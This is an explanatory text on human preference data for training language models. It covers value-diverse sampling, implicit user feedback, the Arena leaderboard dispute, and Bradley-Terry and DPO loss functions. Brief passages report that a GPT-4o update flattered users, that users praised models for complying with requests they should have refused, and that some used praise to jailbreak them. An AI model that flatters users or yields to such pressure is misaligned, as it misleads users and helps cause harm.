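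To find out whether this happens in practice, the researchers compared people's choices with what models write. They used two dimensions of values that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, which put less weight on these and more on reason. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy, tolerance and environmental protection.

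The survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or a wedding toast. For each, Llama 3.3 70B wrote several short answers from different perspectives. The researchers picked one from each end of a dimension and a balanced one, then added Llama's default answer. About 70% of the prompts concerned Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions, and the rest concerned gender roles or individualism. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose their favourite of the four answers for 20 prompts.

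The researchers gave each choice 1 point if it was secular-rational, 0.5 if balanced and 0 if traditional, then averaged each person's points. They did the same for self-expression and survival. People's scores varied widely within every country, but the distributions for the five countries looked much alike.

Next, 21 language models answered the same prompts freely, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer leaned further towards one end than the balanced answer did. In English, nearly all the models scored as secular-rational and self-expressive. The tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models leaned towards traditional and survival values.

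Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers align with only 41% of human preference scores. They took the lowest score that any model received on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure is therefore the share of people whose values fall in the models' range, not the share of the models' answers that people liked.

People often preferred the default answer. They chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random choice among four answers. The main analysis excludes these choices for a good reason: the default was usually secular-rational or self-expressive, so including it would often have given that side two of the four options. But the exclusion also removes the best evidence that many people are satisfied with what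 a model writes by default.

It also leaves few choices per person. An American who judged 20 prompts would have seen about 14 on the two dimensions and, at the average rate, picked the default on eight or nine of them, leaving five or six choices to determine their scores on both dimensions together. Someone who picked at random among the other three answers would score near "balanced" on average, but with so few choices their score could easily be far from that in either direction. Some of the variation between people is therefore probably chance, and the 41% depends on that variation. The evidence that the models are uniform is stronger, because the researchers sampled 20 answers from each model to every prompt.

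### Negatively correlated sampling

Developers usually generate candidate responses by asking a model the same question several times. The model picks each word with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, so the answers differ in wording, but they may still express the same values. In one study, GPT-4o responded four times to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" All four replies began "Of course!" and most went on to ask what was on the user's mind.

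Across the models, sets of four such answers to the survey's prompts contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. If each answer independently had a 4% chance of being traditional, four answers would include one with probability

1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15.

Reaching 60% this way would take 23 answers, far more than anyone wants to read. In practice it would take even more, since for some prompts the chance is probably close to zero.

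Zhang and colleagues' alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They implement it with a single request:

1. The developer sends the model the user's prompt and asks it to "generate four responses that represent diverse values".
2. The model writes the four answers one after another. Each new answer depends on those already written, so the model can avoid repeating them.
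3. A program splits the text into four separate answers.
4. The annotator sees these as an ordinary candidate set and picks one.

When asked about procrastination in this way, GPT-4o gave one reply that welcomed the chat, one that offered to talk through the task, one that suggested starting with five minutes of work and one that said life isn't all about productivity. Across all the prompts, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%, even though the request didn't mention either value.

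The researchers then tested whether a model could learn more from such sets. They took prompts from PRISM and prepared three versions of the data: four independent answers from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and four negatively correlated answers from Llama. A GPT-4o judge picked the answer in each set that best expressed a given value. After training on these choices, the model answered new prompts, and the same judge compared its answers with those of the untrained model. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, trained first to imitate the chosen answers and then with DPO.

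| Value to be learned | Independent answers, one model | Original PRISM answers, 21 models | Negatively correlated answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

If all four candidates express the same values, the judge's choice among them is arbitrary, and the DPO training pairs contain no information about the value. Using more models helped only a little because most wrote similar answers.

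Zhang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, imitation alone, and putting ten examples in the prompt without any training. They report that negatively correlated sampling improved the results for every method and value, with win rates of around 70–90% after training. The advantage was large overall and appeared with both models, but their detailed results are less uniform. When they put examples in the prompt to steer the 8B model towards survival values, it won 42.8% of comparisons with the new candidates and 49.4% with PRISM's original ones. For secular-rational values, the larger Llama model reached only 55% after reinforcement learning.

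An automated judge, not a person, chose the answers in this experiment. It matched the researchers' labels on 86% of a small test set for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival dimension. Zhang and colleagues argue that its errors matter little because the experiment tests whether a model can learn whatever the judge prefers. This is a good defence of the claim that uniform candidates prevent learning, but it doesn't show that people with traditional values would like the trained model's answers, or even recognise them as traditional.

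The two dimensions also don't cover everything people care about in an answer. This hardly matters for the negative result, because if ordinary candidate sets miss differences as broad as religious versus secular, they probably miss subtler ones too. The researchers concede that their positive result is weaker, because they measured the improvement only on these dimensions. Asking for "diverse values" might do nothing for someone who mainly wants a shorter answer.

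### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect the Community Alignment dataset in 2025. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, and 66% are in languages other than English. In each comparison, the annotator chose one of four answers, so developers learn which answer the annotator preferred but not how the other three compare.

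In the first turn of a conversation, an annotator saw four answers from Llama 3.3 70B, three negatively correlated and one default. In later turns, all four were negatively correlated. Annotators responded to some prepared prompts and wrote others themselves, having been told to raise something that mattered to them or reflected their values. That instruction probably produced more conversations about religion, family and politics than ordinary use would.

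At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions on the same prompt differ. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

Llama wrote all the candidates, so the dataset can include only perspectives that Llama produces when asked for diverse values. In their exploratory study for the survey, with about 200 people in each country, the researchers avoided this limit by letting participants write the reply they would have wanted. Such replies take longer to collect, but developers can use them to find what a candidate set is missing.

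## Feedback left by users during ordinary use

Unlike annotators, most users never judge the answers they receive. The user who needed the date of the fall of the Berlin Wall for a photo caption would probably copy the short answer and close the window. If given the long answer, that user might write "just the date, please", press a thumbs-down button or put up with it.

Pressing the button would be explicit feedback, because the user knows they are giving an opinion. The message would be implicit feedback, because the user only wants a shorter answer and the developer has to infer that the first one was unsatisfactory. The table lists the usual signals, starting with the least direct.

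| Signal | Who leaves it | What must be true for it to show a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Click | Almost everyone who uses a search page | The system's wording led to the click, rather than the price, the picture or the position in the list |
| Follow-up message | Users who continue the conversation | The message reacts to the last answer, and the developer interprets it correctly |
| Thumbs up or down | The few users who stop to press a button | The user is judging the answer, and silent users would judge it similarly |
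| Star rating | The few users who stop to rate | The user is rating the output itself, and means by four stars what others mean |
| Vote between two answers | People who visit a site to compare systems | The voter has read both answers and wants from them what other users would want |

### Thumbs and the tone of messages

Few users press the thumbs up or thumbs down buttons. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed nine weeks of logs from Cider Chat, a coding assistant for Google's developers. The 372 developers in their sample wrote about 36,000 messages and gave a thumbs up or down about 200 times, or on 0.6% of turns. These ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at least two-thirds of the developers never rated a response.

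The researchers looked for a more common signal in the tone of the developers' messages. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash classify every message that followed a reply, assuming that an annoyed message meant the reply was unsatisfactory. About 7% of all messages were negative and 1% positive, which gave more than 13 times as many signals as the thumbs. Pasted error messages often looked negative, so the researchers used a second prompt to separate the developer's own words from the error log. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones in 75% of cases. Tone also tended to agree with the thumbs (p < 0.01), but only 32 turns had both a thumb and a non-neutral tone.

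Tone shows how someone feels about a reply, which can differ from how good the reply is. As Nam and colleagues acknowledge, a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with one that contains a subtle mistake. The sample also included only people who had made more than ten requests, so it excluded anyone who gave up on the assistant before then.

Even when users rate only 0.6% of replies, a large company collects many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI added these ratings to the reward signal for its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, but soon withdrew the update because the model flattered users.

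### Stars and clicks at eBay

Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, replaced the simulated users of earlier research with real customers of eBay, where a system translated English product titles into Spanish. A customer who moved the mouse over a translated title saw the original and an invitation to rate the translation out of five stars. The researchers had 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. Half the titles had five stars.

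To check these ratings, three bilingual experts rated a balanced sample of 1,000 titles. The customers' average ratings were almost unrelated to the experts', with a rank correlation of −0.05. For example, customers gave the title of a listing for beans in three colours an average of 1.0, and the experts gave it 4.66. The experts also agreed poorly with one another, with a kappa of 0.12, but this version of kappa treats four stars against five as a complete disagreement, so it understates how similar their ratings were.

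Three other annotators judged whether they agreed with 2,000 customer ratings. A majority agreed with only 42.3% of them, mostly high ratings. A customer who gives one star may be unhappy with the picture, the product or the whole transaction. Customers also had no instructions on what the stars meant, whereas the experts had guidelines for treating missing information as more serious than clumsy grammar. Some of the mismatch could therefore come from different standards.

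The researchers then tested whether a translation system could learn from the star ratings anyway. They started with a system trained on parliamentary debates, film subtitles and other general text, but no product titles. They trained it further on eBay's logged translations, giving more weight to those with more stars, then repeated the training with the stars shuffled at random. Both versions had a BLEU score of 28.19, slightly below that of the original system.

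A separate model built to predict the stars did little better, with a rank correlation of 0.10 between its predictions and the real ratings. The same kind of model predicted BLEU scores with a correlation of 0.87, so its design was not the main problem. When the researchers used the predicted stars in training, the system's predicted ratings rose but its translations did not improve, because the model overrated translations with serious faults.

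Ignoring the stars and training the system to reproduce all the logged translations as if they were correct worked much better, raising BLEU by six points. Using only the five-star translations was not significantly better than using a random selection of the same size, but 55% of the random selection also had five stars, which makes the comparison less decisive. Still, since the full set did at least as well, the gain must have come mostly from learning to translate titles as eBay's existing system did.

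The clicks came from searches in which a customer typed a query in Spanish, and eBay translated it into English, searched for products and translated their titles back into Spanish. One customer who searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) clicked on a title that used "cerradura", a different word for a lock. The customer had found something of interest, but would probably have preferred the word they had typed. The researchers therefore rewarded the system for using words from the query. They used 164,065 clicked titles, after discarding 85% of the original records to limit errors from the search and the translation of the query.

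| Training | BLEU | Query words that appear in the title |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 28.38 | 46% |
| Logged translations, weighted by stars | 28.19 | not reported |
| Logged translations, weighted by shuffled stars | 28.19 | not reported |
| Reproducing all rated translations | 34.47 | 63% |
| Reproducing only five-star translations | 34.35 | not reported |
| Reproducing a random selection of the same size | 34.16 | not reported |
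| Reproducing all clicked translations | 34.39 | 63% |
| Clicked translations, with a reward for query words | 34.52 | 68% |

Query recall, the share of query words that appear in the translated titles, rose from 46% to 68%. Training the system to reproduce the clicked translations, without any reward, had already raised it to 63%. The feedback therefore added about 5 of the 22 percentage points, and only about 0.1 of the 6.1-point gain in BLEU. Some gain in query recall was likely, because the researchers trained the system to use the customers' words and then measured whether it did.

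The clicks only determined which titles entered the data, while the reward came from the words of the query. The researchers did not compare clicked titles with those customers skipped, so the experiment does not show that clicks reflect translation quality.

### Feedback in conversation logs

Users' follow-up messages can explain what was wrong with an answer. Researchers often study these messages in two public collections. WildChat contains conversations from users who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models.

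Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled the user's messages in 109 of these conversations. They counted a message as negative feedback if the user rephrased the request, pointed out or corrected an error, or asked for something the answer had left out. Praise was rare, but by this definition the user's second message contained feedback in 30 of 34 WildChat conversations.

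For a larger analysis, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback. From each collection they took 1,000 requests whose answers users had praised, 1,000 whose answers users had complained about and 1,000 chosen at random. An automatic toxicity detector rated the requests that led to praise as slightly more toxic. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising models for complying with requests that the models should have refused. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of these users were trying to "jailbreak" the model, or get it to ignore its safety rules, and used praise to encourage it. A developer who rewards every praised answer would therefore reward some harmful ones.

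GPT-4o-mini detected feedback poorly. It found only 36% of the hand-labelled feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Random mistakes would tend to hide a difference in toxicity rather than create one, but these mistakes may not have been random.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than those in the logs, write new answers to requests whose first answers had drawn complaints. In one version they gave it only the request, and in another they also gave it the old answer and the complaint. As a control, they had it answer randomly chosen requests. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations of each kind.

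With WildChat data, Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, rose from 6.09 to 6.19 after training on random requests and to 6.38 with requests that had led to complaints. It reached 6.86 when GPT-4o-mini had seen the complaints before writing the answers. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users, Vicuna's score rose from 26.0 to 28.7 with random requests and to 28.0 with requests that had led to complaints, but fell to 23.4 with answers that took account of the complaints. Mistral's score rose from −19 to 56 with random requests, but only to 32 with answers that took account of complaints. As at eBay, much of the benefit came from imitating better output, and the feedback added little or even did harm.

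Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows these requests less closely. Their training method could produce this habit. Suppose a user asks for a plot and then complains that the y-axis has no label. The new answer includes the label, and the model learns to give that answer to the original request. Across thousands of examples, it learns to add things that users didn't ask for.

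### WildReward and the 572 complaints

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, used WildChat to fit a reward model. They first had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, classify 10,000 follow-up messages. It labeled about 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. The researchers read a sample and found that 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

Because users rarely praised answers, the researchers broadened their definition of satisfaction. They sorted users' messages into five levels: rejection, correction, neutrality, positive engagement and satisfaction. A relevant follow-up question could count as positive engagement. They also relabelled 12,310 neutral messages as positive because each closely resembled a positive message within two turns of it. After discarding the remaining neutral messages, they had 186,000 labelled answers, and their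 figures imply that roughly 30% of the labels were positive. Most of the positive labels depend on the assumption that a user who stays on the subject is satisfied.

Some negative labels were wrong because users had complained when the model rightly refused a dangerous request, and the refusal was recorded as a bad answer. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b review the complaints for justified refusals, and corrected about 572 labels. They then fitted reward models of two sizes to the data with a method that accounts for the order of the levels.

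The 572 labels made up only 0.3% of the dataset, but they had a large effect on the smaller reward model. One test pairs a harmful request with a refusal and an answer, and measures how often the reward model scores the refusal higher. It did so 90.4% of the time with the corrections and 28.5% without them, which is well below the 50% expected from guessing.

The corrections also made the model worse at recognising when an answer is harmless. On ordinary requests, it preferred the helpful response 97.0% of the time without the corrections and 72.0% with them. Liu and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of WildChat answers were refusals, so the reward model had few other examples of when a refusal is right. This may explain why so few labels had such a large effect.

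Peng and colleagues compared their larger reward model with eight conventional ones trained on preference pairs. Theirs did best on a difficult test of whether a model can ignore style and choose the factually correct answer, scoring 69.7% while the best of the others scored 62.8%. It ranked in the middle at predicting human preferences, scoring 62.5% while the others ranged from 59.2% to 64.6%. Reward models also did better when the same amount of feedback came from ten times as many users.

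The reward model was also useful in training. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B generate eight answers to each prompt, then trained it with DPO on the answers the reward model scored highest and lowest. Llama's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model scored the answers. When Llama generated all the answers before training began, rather than new ones as it learned, the average reached only 58.6.

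### How both results can hold

Liu and colleagues found feedback in most follow-up messages, while Peng and colleagues found it in fewer than one in five. Their definitions account for some of this difference. If a user reads the short answer about the Berlin Wall and asks why the border opened that night, Liu and colleagues might count the question as a complaint because it requests missing information, but Peng and colleagues might count it as positive engagement. The samples also differed greatly, since Liu and colleagues read 34 complete WildChat conversations and Peng and colleagues read 10,000 single exchanges.

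The two teams also used the feedback differently. Liu and colleagues trained models on answers written in response to individual complaints, so each misunderstood complaint could produce a bad example to imitate. Peng and colleagues fitted a reward model to 186,000 labels, which can average out some random errors and can score new answers written during training. They lost nearly all of their gain when they used answers written in advance, which is closer to what Liu and colleagues did. Feedback can therefore be too noisy to learn from one message at a time and still be useful in bulk. But the teams trained different models and mostly used different benchmarks, so their results can't show which difference in method mattered most.

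Averaging does not remove errors that all point the same way. Both teams found that some users who wanted something harmful judged the model by whether it complied. WildReward corrects for complaints about justified refusals but describes no similar check on praise for harmful answers.

### Votes on Arena

A vote between two answers needs the least interpretation. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023. The site later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous language models and votes for one or declares a tie. The operator fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and ranks the language models by the resulting scores. People may vote as often as they like, but Arena counts only votes cast before it reveals the models' names.

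In a funding announcement, LMArena (2026) claimed more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. The figure does not show how many of them vote or why they visit. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, describes the voters as "a large community of model enthusiasts". Liu and colleagues also note that people visit the site to evaluate models, and that their conversations are shorter than those in WildChat and contain more odd or poorly defined tasks. Someone who tries a riddle on two models may clearly prefer one answer, but someone who has to act on the answers may prefer the other.

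AI companies nevertheless pay attention to these votes. According to LMArena, OpenAI, Google and xAI all use its evaluations to improve their models for "production use cases and user preferences". LMArena sells evaluations to AI developers, so it has an interest in saying this. Using an evaluation to choose between models is also different from training on the votes, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Nano's judge model.

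### The dispute over private testing

Companies can also test unreleased models on the site under code names. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. The companies learned the scores and could choose which version to release, but the leaderboard showed only released models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

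Their main objection is statistical. A model's measured score is its true strength plus some error, because only a limited number of people have voted. If a company tests N versions and publishes the highest score, then

E[max(score₁, …, score_N)] > E[score_k],

where E means the average over many repetitions and score_k is the score of any one version. This is true even if the versions are identical, because the company picks the one with the luckiest votes.

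Singh and colleagues showed the effect by submitting the same model twice without telling the operator. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, or a standard error of about 11. If the errors are normally distributed, picking the best of two identical versions adds about 6 points on average, the best of ten adds 16, and the best of 27 adds 21.

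The researchers give much larger figures from a simulation in which the versions also differed in strength. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, which cannot both describe the same simulation. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Arena also pointed out, correctly, that the margins of error of the identical copies overlap. This doesn't answer the researchers' criticism, because a company that publishes the higher of two scores still gets an inflated score even if they differ only by chance.

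The two sides also disagreed about access. Singh and colleagues called private testing an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies, and found no private models from academic laboratories. Arena answered that its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could take part. But in the same reply it promised that a future version would state explicitly that everyone may test several variants, which suggests the earlier rules were unclear.

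Companies that take part gain data as well as scores, because those that run their own models see every prompt the site sends them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Arena said that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. It also accused the researchers of undercounting open models, whose share it put at 40.9% rather than 8.8%. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models that publish only their weights (29.7%), and the two together make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

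To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained a model on mixtures with and without it. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that a language model judges this test, so the result doesn't establish how people would vote. It does suggest that a company can use the data to improve its model's answers to the kind of prompts Arena's visitors write. The researchers found limited benefits on other tasks.

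Arena's best reply to the statistical objection is that new votes remove the bias. A version that scored well by luck will lose that advantage once thousands of other people have judged it. Under its April 2026 rules, Arena marks a score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes.

New votes will not lower the score of a version that Arena's visitors really prefer. Arena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That argument works only if the visitors want what other users want. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that, according to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025), was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* reports that the ordinary version did much worse when Arena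 tested it. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires developers to confirm in writing that the version they tested is the one they will release.

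## Turning judgements into a score

Arena has enough votes to estimate each language model's strength directly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites a ranking of 130 models based on more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model. A developer who wants to score individual answers has far less data. A typical preference dataset compares each answer with only one other, usually once, and the developer also needs scores for answers that nobody has judged. Arena and the developer can both use the Bradley-Terry model, but the developer has to compute each score from the answer's text.

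### The Bradley-Terry model

Suppose every answer has a fixed score r. An annotator's impression of the answer is this score plus an error, which may come from taste, mood or inattention. The annotator picks answer A over answer B if their impression of A is higher, which happens when r_A − r_B is larger than the error for B minus the error for A. The model assumes that this difference between errors follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve similar to the normal distribution. A logistic variable falls below any value t with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), so

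P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The right-hand side is σ(r_A − r_B), with the same σ as in the DPO formula earlier. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. If the errors followed a normal distribution instead, this would be a model that Thurstone proposed in 1927. It makes similar predictions, but the logistic version is easier to calculate.

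To fit the model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If an annotator preferred output w to output l, the loss for that pair is

−log σ(r_w − r_l).

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.05 when the preferred output leads by 3, and 3.05 when it trails by 3. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

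A language model can learn to produce these scores as follows:

1. The developer takes a language model that already follows instructions and removes its last layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word. A new layer, with random weights at first, turns that state into a single number.
2. The network reads the input followed by the preferred output, and the number at the end is r_w. It then reads the same input followed by the rejected output, which gives r_l.
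3. The developer computes the loss and adjusts the weights of the whole network to reduce it.
4. The process repeats for the other pairs in the dataset.

The network scores all outputs with the same weights, so one comparison can affect the scores of similar outputs. This lets the network score an answer it has never seen, but it can also learn a wrong pattern, for example that long answers are good.

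A single choice between two outputs is treated in training as a 100% preference, so the loss for that pair keeps falling as the gap between their scores widens and never reaches a minimum. A network that memorised its training pairs would become far too confident. Developers have therefore usually trained on the data only once. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that this rule is too strict, because eight of their eighteen best reward models had been trained on the data twice.

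### Scores for different inputs

If a developer adds 10 to the score of every answer about the Berlin Wall, the differences between those scores stay the same, and so does the loss. Comparisons between answers to the same question therefore can't determine whether the best answer about the Berlin Wall deserves a higher score than the best answer about income tax. The network still scores both, but the difference between the two scores depends on incidental details of training.

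The lack of a common scale across questions does no harm when a developer uses the scores to choose between answers to the same question. It matters if the developer discards every answer below a fixed score, since this could remove good answers to one question and keep bad answers to another. Many reinforcement learning methods avoid the problem by generating several answers to each input and subtracting their average score. Sun and colleagues propose putting the scores on a common scale by asking annotators to compare answers to different questions, although it may be hard to say whether a wedding toast is better than an explanation of income tax.

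### Testing the assumptions

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B. The model fits this with a gap of

r_A − r_B = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85.

If 70% also prefer B to C, the gap between those two is 0.85. The gap between A and C is then 1.69, so the model predicts that 84.5% prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared them.

That prediction can be wrong even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose 70% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 30% rank them C, B, A. Then 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer A to C. Other mixtures of consistent annotators could keep the first two figures at 70% while the third falls anywhere from 40% to 100%. A developer can test the assumption by collecting some comparisons of A with C.

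There may even be no overall order to find. If one annotator ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best the model can do is give all three answers the same score and predict 50% for each pair.

The model also assumes that the preference between two answers doesn't depend on which others are available. This matters when annotators choose from more than two answers, as they did for Community Alignment. The usual extension, the Plackett-Luce model, sets each answer's probability of being chosen to exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all the candidates. Say half of annotators prefer the short answer about the Berlin Wall and half prefer the long one. If the developer adds a second short answer with almost the same wording, the people who want a short answer will probably split evenly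 between the two, giving each short answer 25% of the choices and the long one 50%. Fitted to these choices, the model scores the long answer ln 2, or 0.69, higher than each short one and predicts that it would win 67% of direct comparisons, although the true figure is still 50%.

Finally, the model assumes that every judge's errors have the same spread, so a gap of 0.85 means a 70% chance of choosing the higher-scored output whether the annotator is careful or careless. Sun and colleagues point out that the same formula fits a population whose members each choose consistently but disagree with one another, and a population whose members each waver. A developer who sees only a gap of 0.85 can't tell whether 30% of people firmly prefer B, the lower-scored output, or everyone finds the choice difficult.

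### Ties and strength of preference

The simplest way to include ties is to train on the share of annotators who preferred each output. With q as the share that preferred A, and d as r_A − r_B, Kreutzer and colleagues minimised

−[q log σ(d) + (1 − q) log(1 − σ(d))].

If seven out of ten annotators chose A, this loss is lowest when A's score is 0.85 higher than B's. A developer can count a tie as half a vote for each side, which brings the scores closer together.

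*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) handles ties in longer rankings by adding up the probabilities of all the strict rankings that a tie allows. If A and B tie ahead of C, the orders A-B-C and B-A-C both count as correct, so training pushes C below the other two. But when only two outputs are compared and they tie, the probabilities of the two possible orders add up to 1, so the loss is always zero. The tie then has no effect on training, although it is good evidence that the two outputs deserve similar scores.

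Another method gives ties their own probability. It assumes that annotators declare a tie when the difference they perceive is smaller than a threshold t. Then A wins with probability σ(d − t), B wins with probability σ(−d − t), and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With equal scores and a threshold of 0.5, about 24% of judgements would be ties. Further thresholds can separate "better" from "much better", and the developer can estimate them from the data. The method assumes that all annotators use the same thresholds.

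Developers can also subtract a margin m from the gap and minimise −log σ(r_w − r_l − m), using a larger m for stronger preferences. This is easy to add to existing training code, but developers have to decide how much larger to make the margin for "much better".

### Learning from ratings

For ratings, the usual choice is to minimise the squared error, averaged over all outputs:

(rating − r)².

The ratings set the level of the scores as well as the gaps between them, so a developer can compare scores for different inputs. This loss suits scales with roughly equal steps, such as direct assessment from 0 to 100. On a five-point scale, it treats the step from one to two as equal to the step from four to five, which annotators may not intend. It also trains the model to predict the average rating, so an output that half the annotators rate one and half rate five gets the same score as an output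 that everyone rates three.

In a 2018 study, Kreutzer and colleagues fitted one reward model to ratings with squared error and another to pairwise comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. They tested both on 1,314 new translations by correlating the models' scores with the number of edits needed to match a reference. Better translations need fewer edits, so a good model should show a strong negative correlation. The correlation was −0.22 for the model trained on ratings and −0.13 for the one trained on comparisons, neither of which is strong.

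The experiment also shows why it can be useful to fit a reward model. Training the translation system directly on the 800 rated translations raised its BLEU score by only 0.5 points, about half the gain it made with the reward model. However, some of the extra gain may have come from other data. To stop the reward model memorising the human ratings, the researchers drew 80% of its training batches from 90,000 other translations that they had scored with BLEU.

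Developers can also turn ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-rated translation as the preferred one, as the translation metric ReMedy does.

Ordinal regression is for categories that have an order but no known distances between them. WildReward, the reward model that Peng and colleagues trained on users' follow-up messages, has four levels: rejection (1), correction (2), positive engagement (3) and satisfaction (4). Instead of predicting a number directly, the network estimates the probability that the level y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss for one answer is

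−Σ [1(y > k) log P(y > k) + (1 − 1(y > k)) log(1 − P(y > k))], summed over k = 1, 2, 3,

where 1(y > k) equals 1 if the true level is above k and 0 otherwise. For an answer at level 3, the correct responses to the three questions are yes, yes and no. If the network gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.6 − ln 0.9 ≈ 0.72, most of it from the uncertain second question.

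The reward is 1 plus the sum of the three probabilities, which is 2.6 in this example. Peng and colleagues chose ordinal regression partly because its loss doesn't assume equal steps between levels. Their reward formula still does, since moving up any level adds one point. The method suits feedback from ordinary use, where each person typically sees only one answer and can't compare it with another.

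### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation starts from the goal of ordinary RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from the starting model. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives output y for a particular input, and p(y) the probability after training. The goal is to maximise the average, over the outputs the trained system writes, of

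r(y) − β log(p(y) / p₀(y)).

The second part is the penalty for leaving the starting model, and β controls its size. The derivation takes four steps.

1. The system that maximises this average has probabilities p_opt(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. It favours outputs with high rewards in proportion to how likely they already were, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see that this is the best solution, substitute it into the goal, which becomes β log Z minus β times the average of log(p(y) / p_opt(y)). That average can't be negative, and it is zero only when p equals p_opt.
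2. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β log(p_opt(y) / p₀(y)) + β log Z.
3. Nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible output. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same input, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels.
4. Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry loss, with the system in training in place of p_opt, gives

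−log σ(β log(p(w) / p₀(w)) − β log(p(l) / p₀(l))).

Everything in this formula is a probability that a language model can calculate, and the change in an output's probability replaces its reward.

With β at 0.1, the system fits a 70% preference when training has multiplied the preferred output's probability by a factor about 4,800 times the rejected output's, since 0.1 × ln 4,800 ≈ 0.85. Small changes per word can produce this ratio because an output's probability is the product of its words' probabilities. In a 200-word answer, an increase of about 4% per word is enough.

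The derivation relies on all the Bradley-Terry assumptions, so DPO has the same problems. The derivation also means that a system trained with DPO can score outputs, as long as the developer keeps the starting model for comparison. *RewardBench* (2024), an early test of reward models, included DPO systems on this basis.

### Approval and disapproval without pairs

DPO needs two outputs for the same input, but a thumbs-up button collects a judgement of only one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, or KTO, works with such unpaired judgements. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

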